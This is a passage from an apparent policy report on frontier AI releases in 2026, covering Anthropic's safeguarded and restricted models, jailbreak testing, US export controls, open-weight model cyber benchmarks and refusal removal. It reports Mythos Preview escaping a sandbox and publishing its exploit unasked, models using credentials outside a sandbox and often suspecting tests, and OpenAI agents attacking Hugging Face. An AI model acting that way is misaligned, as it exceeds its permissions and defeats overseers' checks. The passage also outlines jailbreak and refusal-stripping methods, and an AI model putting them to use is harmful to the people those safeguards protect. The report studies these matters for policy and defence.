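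The model itself could also steal its weights. In a test of an early version, a simulated user told Mythos Preview to escape from a sealed computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It escaped and emailed the researcher, who was not expecting the message. Without being asked, it then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic stressed that the sealed computer was separate from the systems holding the weights, and that the model had not shown it could reach them.

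Limiting access to about fifty organisations did not protect against this kind of failure, because it happened in Anthropic's own testing. Staff had been using early versions since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic had been worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use, the first time it had held such a review. It described Mythos Preview as its best-behaved model so far but also probably its riskiest in this respect, since staff gave a more capable model more freedom and checked on it less often.

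## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one model for the public and for vetted users

On 9 June 2026, two months after giving Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations, Anthropic released a new model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which came with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and only a few vetted partners could use it. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both versions from foreigners, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

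Anthropic had reduced the danger of Mythos Preview by limiting who could use it, but it made Fable 5 available to everyone and tried to limit what they could do with it. In its launch post, Anthropic also said it planned a version for biologists without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards still on. Vetted users would get only the risky abilities their work required.

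### The safeguards and what they cost users

Fable 5 combines refusal training, filters and monitoring. The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that can stop the main model from responding. No single layer is reliable, but an attacker has to get past all of them. If training stopped 90% of harmful requests, the classifiers stopped 99% of the rest, and monitoring caught half of the remainder in time to stop it, one harmful request in 2,000 would succeed. These numbers are invented, and more requests would succeed if the tricks that get past one layer also tend to get past the others.

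The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice. An attacker whose request is flagged gets no more help than Opus 4.8 already offered.

Cybersecurity requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, such as a list of the flaws in a program. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block some requests that it considered probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger than for any earlier model. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers should not unlock anything dangerous.

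At launch the classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. If one session in 10,000 came from an attacker, and the classifiers caught every attacker while interrupting 5% of sessions, 499 of every 500 interrupted sessions would be harmless. The interruptions also affected some users more than others. Opus 4.8 answered most questions about biology and chemistry, so a biologist may hardly have used Fable 5 at all. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, but thought the model was obviously the best available.

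Anthropic also required every customer to let it keep their data for 30 days, including those who used the model through another company's cloud. It promised not to train models on the data. Stored records help detect attackers like the Iranian user who split his spying software into small pieces, because each piece can look harmless until somebody compares the sessions. The rule gives customers less privacy, and Anthropic admitted that it hurt the company's relationship with them.

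### How well the safeguards did in tests

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Each request was a single message, though, so the test didn't cover a patient attacker who sends many.

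The AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that about a year earlier, Anthropic had invited the public to attack another of its defences, and people broke it completely after five days and roughly 3,700 hours of combined work. A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is therefore only moderately reassuring, even though Anthropic says all of Fable 5's testers together spent thousands of hours.

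Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak of the safeguards. It aimed to make finding one slow and expensive enough that the company could notice and respond before anyone used the jailbreak widely.

### Eighteen days under export controls

Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June.

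The two sides describe those calls differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes officials who felt that the company did not take their concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call gave no details and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that a White House official told Politico the government had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort.

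The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. The licence requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it shut everyone out that night.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, since every developer's safeguards have similar weaknesses. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, which they said had taken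 the best models away from defenders.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. So Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards and Amazon had found the jailbreak in Fable 5, the public version. This order makes sense if the concern was about unvetted users, because vetted defenders already had permission to do what the jailbreak allowed.

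By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic, it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

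### Why the government acted

Officials gave several reasons. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An administration official told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. The official wanted the model kept locked down until the government strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks.

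Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

Each of these reasons would justify a different response. Repairing the classifiers would address a jailbreak of Fable 5 but would not stop an intruder from using Mythos 5. It is not obvious that either problem requires cutting off British hospitals. The government may have had evidence that it could not share. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied that the dispute had influenced the order.

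In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

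This finding comes from Anthropic, which badly wanted its product back on sale. The claim that government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong also comes from Anthropic. The experts' open letter partly supports the finding, because the signatories considered Anthropic's models good at finding flaws but not uniquely so. However, they were giving a professional opinion about the models in general, not repeating the test.

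Even if the finding is correct, it shows only that the tasks in Amazon's report were easy. The same jailbreak might also work on hard ones. Anthropic says it did not unlock any ability specific to Mythos, while administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. These accounts contradict each other, and independent testers could settle the question by trying the same jailbreak on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do.

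### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to resolve partly because developers and governments had not agreed on how to judge a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria and began drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | It speeds up even experts considerably |
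| Breadth | It works for a few narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known and online |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. The scale would have let both sides argue about something more precise than whether Fable 5 "could be jailbroken", which is probably true of every model.

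A drawback is that the baseline for the first criterion, like the one for marginal risk, changes over time. If an open-weight model gains the same ability next year, the jailbreak's score falls. The scale can help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it doesn't show a government whether the overall danger is acceptable.

### Can public access be nearly as safe as vetted access?

Suppose 20,000 people at vetted organisations use Mythos 5 and 200 million members of the public use Fable 5. If people in both groups are equally likely to attempt an attack, the two risks are equal only if Fable 5's safeguards make an attempt 10,000 times less likely to succeed. Vetting should also keep out many of the people who would try, so the safeguards would have to reduce success even further. The published tests don't come close to demonstrating a reduction that large.

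Anthropic set itself an easier standard, saying that the safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. This claim about marginal risk is more plausible, because most attackers would end up with Opus 4.8's answers, but it holds only as long as no universal jailbreak becomes public.

The clean record in Anthropic's September misuse report is weak evidence, because Fable 5 had been available for only about two months when the report's coverage ended in August.

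The recall did show that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, which would keep the dangerous period short if a universal jailbreak appeared. But a recall can't undo attacks people have already prepared or retrieve a copy somebody has distilled from the model.

The recall was also indiscriminate. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. Other European politicians called Washington's power to do this a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to build its own AI. Some of them may now prefer downloadable models, which nobody can recall. Frequent recalls could therefore push users towards the hardest kind of access to control.

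### Who should be able to block a release

Ten days before the recall, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies must develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

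The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

Agencies had 60 days, until August, to design the scheme, but sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. If so, the government's early access did not prevent the dispute, because the decisive report came afterwards. Thirty days of testing can find some jailbreaks, but the public will keep looking for others as long as the model is available.

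Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The administration rejected compulsory licensing, which Sacks feared would let the biggest companies shape the rules in their favour. Yet in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick describes working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary scheme. That threat makes the voluntary scheme much like licensing, but without published conditions for approval.

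The threat may also lack a legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it. But people who use Fable 5 only exchange text with the model and never see its weights or code. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best argument may be that foreigners could copy the model by distillation. But skilled people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, and the rules exempt its finished form. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

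The same analysis suggests that giving a foreigner the weights would probably count as an export. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, so they would do little once a developer had published a model.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that unless the government considers broader safety rules, its only option may be private letters to individual companies. Members of Congress from both parties questioned Kessler's approach, and he replied that more regulation does not necessarily bring more security. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal.

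Anthropic has the better argument about procedure. To stop a dangerous release, a government must act quickly and may need to keep some evidence secret, but a court or an independent body could review that evidence within days. The classified test in the executive order will not provide this check by itself, because outsiders cannot see how the government reaches its verdict.

### The November versions

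Anthropic repeated the two-version release with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it recently expanded its verification programmes for cyberdefenders and life scientists. The cybersecurity programme now also covers less powerful models such as Claude Opus 5.5, so vetted users can now get lighter safeguards across much of the company's range.

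Businesses outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. They do not have to qualify for the full model, but the product limits what the model does for them.

In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks it removed had been stopping harmless requests. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards barely reduced performance there. But Fable still blocks most biology research.

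Anthropic is also preparing a system that monitors requests on the customer's own computers, so that businesses can have safety checks without handing over 30 days of data.

These measures do little to prevent loss of control, because the public and the vetted users get the same underlying model. The classifiers screen for dangerous subjects and may miss an agent that exceeds its permissions during an ordinary coding job. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. That is a large improvement, but Help Net Security also reports that the 5.2 models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. They may behave less carefully when they do not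 suspect one.

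## Kimi K3, a leading model anyone can download

On 16 July 2026, five weeks after the launch of Fable 5, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3. People could use it immediately through Moonshot's app and API, and on 27 July the company published the weights on Hugging Face. The licence allows anyone to download, modify and run the model, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

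Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), admits that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but says it consistently beat the other models in the comparison. Moonshot was therefore about to make a model close to the best closed ones downloadable, with no way to recall it, while Anthropic was still blocking many of Fable 5's answers about hacking and biology.

### Who can run a model this large

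K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 43 times as many as the largest LLaMA. It is a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised parts that uses only a few of them for each token (16 of 896 in K3). About 104 billion weights are active at a time. This saves computing power but not memory, because the next token may need different experts.

K3.1 Pro, a later model of the same size, takes up about 5.6 terabytes at its usual precision and 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed file alone would fill 18 of them. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips. At $25,000 a chip, the price used earlier for Llama 3.1, 64 chips would cost $1.6 million. Renting them at $2 an hour each, roughly what Seger and colleagues assumed in 2023, would cost about $3,000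 a day, though newer chips may cost more.

A government, a large company or a successful ransomware gang could afford this. Most other people will use K3 on somebody else's servers. At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output. Other companies can host the model too.

Those other hosts decide for themselves what to monitor and whom to ban. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two conditions in the later model's licence. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year needs an agreement with Moonshot, and very large products have to display the model's name. Neither condition concerns safety, and a small host seeking criminal customers would not need Moonshot's agreement.

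Open weights also leave each operator responsible for keeping an agent under control. Moonshot warns that K3 can be too proactive and make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are unclear. It advises users to write explicit limits into the model's instructions, but careless operators may never read the warning.

### What the British and American tests found

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 while only Moonshot had the weights. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

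One test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models get partial credit for steps towards an exploit. The highest step is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The other test was the simulated company network that AISI had used for Mythos Preview. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

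| Result | GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in arbitrary code execution | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest |

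UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 was significantly below the best American models. K3 averaged 17 steps on the network, close to the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had reached in AISI's earlier tests. But K3 completed the whole attack once, which no model had done before Mythos Preview in April.

A success rate of one in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If that is K3's true rate, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens of input that its servers have recently processed, and says that more than 90% of input in coding work qualifies. At that share, 100 million tokens of input would cost about $57, so ten attempts of that size might cost around $1,000 including output. However, the true success rate could easily be 2% or 30%, and the simulated network had no defenders.

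Comparing K3's test scores with those of American models may understate its marginal risk. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which a criminal can't do. Someone who asked Fable 5 for help with an attack would usually have got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, or a refusal. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests.

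Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran K3 on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on these scenarios. K3 completed none of the company's hardest tasks, which require finding new flaws in real software.

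These assessments describe tests, and none documents a crime committed with K3. The lack of documented crimes is weak evidence of safety, because investigators who find malicious code often can't tell which model wrote it, and nobody could compile a list like Anthropic's list of 832 banned accounts for people running K3 on their own machines.

### How long a restricted model stays ahead

The lag between closed and open models determines how long a developer can keep an ability from the public by restricting its own model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published shortly before K3's weights came out, measured this lag for hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it was nearly seven months behind. The institute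 had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also warns that these figures can't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances.

Estimates of the lag in general ability are shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Both estimates can be right, because a developer can catch up in ordinary coding before it catches up in building exploits.

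GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, was the first open model to approach Mythos Preview at building exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Given two publicly known flaws, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined them into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing.

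ExploitBench results so far show that open models have improved quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, and ITHome reproduces Moonshot's scores for K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Announced in 2026 | Who can get the weights | ExploitBench score | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | Anyone | 24.4% | British and US governments |
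| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Only its controllers | 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3 | July | Anyone | 32.2% | British and US governments |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Anyone | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Only its controllers | 100% | Moonshot |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | Anyone | 74.7% | Moonshot |

Developers may have used different software and token limits in their tests, so small differences in score mean little. Still, K3.1 Pro came within a few points of Mythos 5, and its weights came out less than five months after Mythos 5 was announced. By then, the best closed models had moved further ahead.

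For defenders, the date when attackers can first get a given ability may matter more than whether closed models stay ahead. Adding AISI's four to seven months to the launch of Mythos Preview on 7 April gives a date between early August and early November. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) for Anthropic, reports that by 17 September CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic thus gave defenders a head start of about five months over attackers who wanted a model without enforceable safeguards. In early November, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known fix.

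A developer can lengthen defenders' head start by telling them about a model before anyone else, but only by as long as it can keep the model secret. It can also make better use of that time, for instance by paying for repairs. Restricting the model for another year would achieve much less once a downloadable model has the same ability.

The open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

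### How distillation carries ability out of a hosted model

Developers of open models can catch up faster by distilling closed models, which means training on their answers. This saves much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers.

This can be cheap. Suppose a laboratory wants a million answers of 5,000 tokens each. At K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, they would cost $75,000, compared with hundreds of millions of dollars to train a leading model from scratch. If the laboratory spread the questions over 1,000 accounts, each account would be used for only 1,000 questions, which is normal for a busy programmer. A limit on questions per account that was strict enough to prevent this would also annoy honest customers.

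Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's relative weakness at hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. If Claude refused to answer questions about hacking, a model trained on its answers would learn little about the subject. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking. Because of the export controls, Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before K3's announcement, so earlier Claude models would have been easier to copy extensively.

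Safeguards on a hosted model can limit what distillation copies. When Fable 5's classifiers send a hacking question to Opus 4.8, a laboratory collecting the answers gets the weaker model's answer. Limiting Mythos 5 to vetted customers protects its answers better, unless one of those customers passes them on. General programming skill is much harder to protect because customers pay for it, and a model that programs well already has some of the skills needed to build exploits.

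Distillation is also a normal research method. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and many also train on other models' outputs with permission. A ban would apply to these uses too. A laboratory abroad that already breaks a supplier's terms might ignore it.

### Why safeguards weaken once the weights are public

Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

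Only the last of these is inside the weights, and it mostly trains the model when to withhold information. That information remains in the weights, so someone who weakens the model's refusals does not have to teach it anything about hacking. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, and that the altered model could still do most of its ordinary work.

Attackers may not need to alter the model. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But AISI, which sells no models, found something similar with other open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the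 testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

### Training a model that never learned

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the beginning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues tested this by filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon, then training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text. These models did about as well as ordinary ones on unrelated subjects but contained little knowledge of the removed topics.

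The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with defences added afterwards. This is the tenfold advantage that the *International AI Safety Report* cites.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, so an agent with a search engine might look up what filtering had kept it from learning. The models were also far smaller than K3. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge, and a well-funded attacker could use far more than 300 million tokens.

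Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out of training data than dangerous biology, such as how to grow a virus, which a model doesn't need for programming. A model can hardly program well without understanding how programs fail, so removing every document that teaches this would make it worse at ordinary work.

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make them (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at hacking challenges and, with access to web search, at biological threats. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, it was slightly more capable than existing open models.

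Seger and colleagues had asked for this kind of test, which is more informative than checking whether the unmodified model will help. The test was also demanding, because OpenAI has better training methods than most attackers. But it only covers methods known at the time, and nobody can withdraw the model if better ones appear.

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger scale with K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October, Beijing time. The company removed material about hacking from the training data and the practice tasks it used to improve the model, according to The Indian Express. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company had verified the results when it announced them.

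If the figures are right, filtering doubled the share of problems that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That would slow an attacker down, but K3.1 Pro still solved about four problems in five, and its ExploitBench score was more than twice that of its predecessor, K3. Improvements in general programming and in carrying out long tasks seem to have outweighed the effect of the missing data.

Another reason may be that Moonshot did not train K3.1 Pro from scratch. ITHome reports that the company built it by training K3 further. Filtering the new material could not remove what K3 had already learned, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on the filtered text. Moonshot's comparison also does not show how much of the difference an attacker could remove by fine-tuning the model on hacking data.

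Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is weak because the frontier includes closed models that only vetted users can reach. An open model could equal the best of them and still comply, which would leave defenders with no head start.

The company published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, as promised. The filtering had changed the model but not the decision to release it.

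### The July letter and its critics

In July, American officials and executives were discussing whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, more than 200 startups wrote to the government opposing an outright ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later, 25 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".

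The letter, reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), compares open weights to the open-source software that supports most of the internet. It argues that open weights let small businesses, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task. It also says that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition would spread the profits from AI more widely.

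The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises their security argument: defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, many independent teams can find and repair weaknesses in open models, and relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. On distillation, the signatories want the law to target unlawful copying and leave the ordinary technique alone.

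Many of them would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. The companies most worried about open weights have interests too. Anthropic, for example, sells access to closed models and loses customers when a free one is good enough.

OpenAI was not among the first signatories. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that Sam Altman welcomed the letter and said he wanted America to win with both kinds of model. OpenAI signed soon afterwards, but Anthropic did not sign. Xinhua counted 32 signatories.

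An incident earlier in July supports the letter's point about defenders. Hugging Face first used Fable 5 to try to analyse an attack by OpenAI's agents, but the model's safeguards couldn't distinguish defensive work from an attack. It then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and contained the attack quickly. Faster vetting might also have solved this problem, but a company under attack can't wait for its application to be approved.

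Anthropic set out the opposing concern in detail two months later, when it published its tests of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's abilities can help defenders, but object that its weak safeguards also make malicious users significantly more capable. AISI likewise lists benefits of open weights, including for its own safety research, but calls the risk of misuse from releasing a model with dangerous abilities persistent and irreversible.

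The two sides are partly answering different questions. The letter makes a good case against banning Chinese models in the United States, since a ban would take them away from law-abiding companies while criminals kept their copies. Its case for publishing the next, more capable model is weaker. The comparison with open-source software is weak here because an attacker with an old copy of K3 has no reason to update it, which is the problem Seger and colleagues raised. Defenders could be given access to a model without letting everyone download it, though they would then depend on the controller to recognise them as defenders.

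### Policy in Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration responded to K3 mainly with threats over intellectual property. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the government would look into whether Chinese companies were stealing American technology and could impose sanctions if they were. Sanctions might discourage distillation and make it harder for a company like Moonshot to do business abroad. But they would not recall weights that had already been released, and sanctions for theft would not apply to a laboratory that trained a dangerous model without copying anyone.

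The government also tests open models. CAISI assessed K3 and GLM-5.3, which is close to the monitoring the NTIA recommended in 2024. But Moonshot did not need a good result to publish K3, and the NTIA's plan also called for restrictions if the evidence became serious enough. American export rules offer little help when a model comes from abroad and Americans download it. In November, Moonshot could still put K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, an American site.

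China has more direct power over Moonshot and Z.ai. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The Indian Express reports that the draft rules cite dangers to critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. The draft was open for public comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

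The effect on open weights depends on whether officials apply the rules to general-purpose models. K3.1 Pro is a coding and office assistant that can also find and exploit software flaws. Developers could keep publishing models like it if the rules covered only specialised hacking tools. But if the rules covered any model with that ability, publishing one on a foreign website might count as an export, and Chinese companies could need permission to release their best models.

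## The Hugging Face attack, loss of control inside the developer

On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the model-hosting company Hugging Face reported a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but that the company did not know which model they used. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and that the attack had happened during a test.

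OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage, and nobody there had told it to attack anyone. The fullest account is OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August. On the same day METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its own inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

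### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

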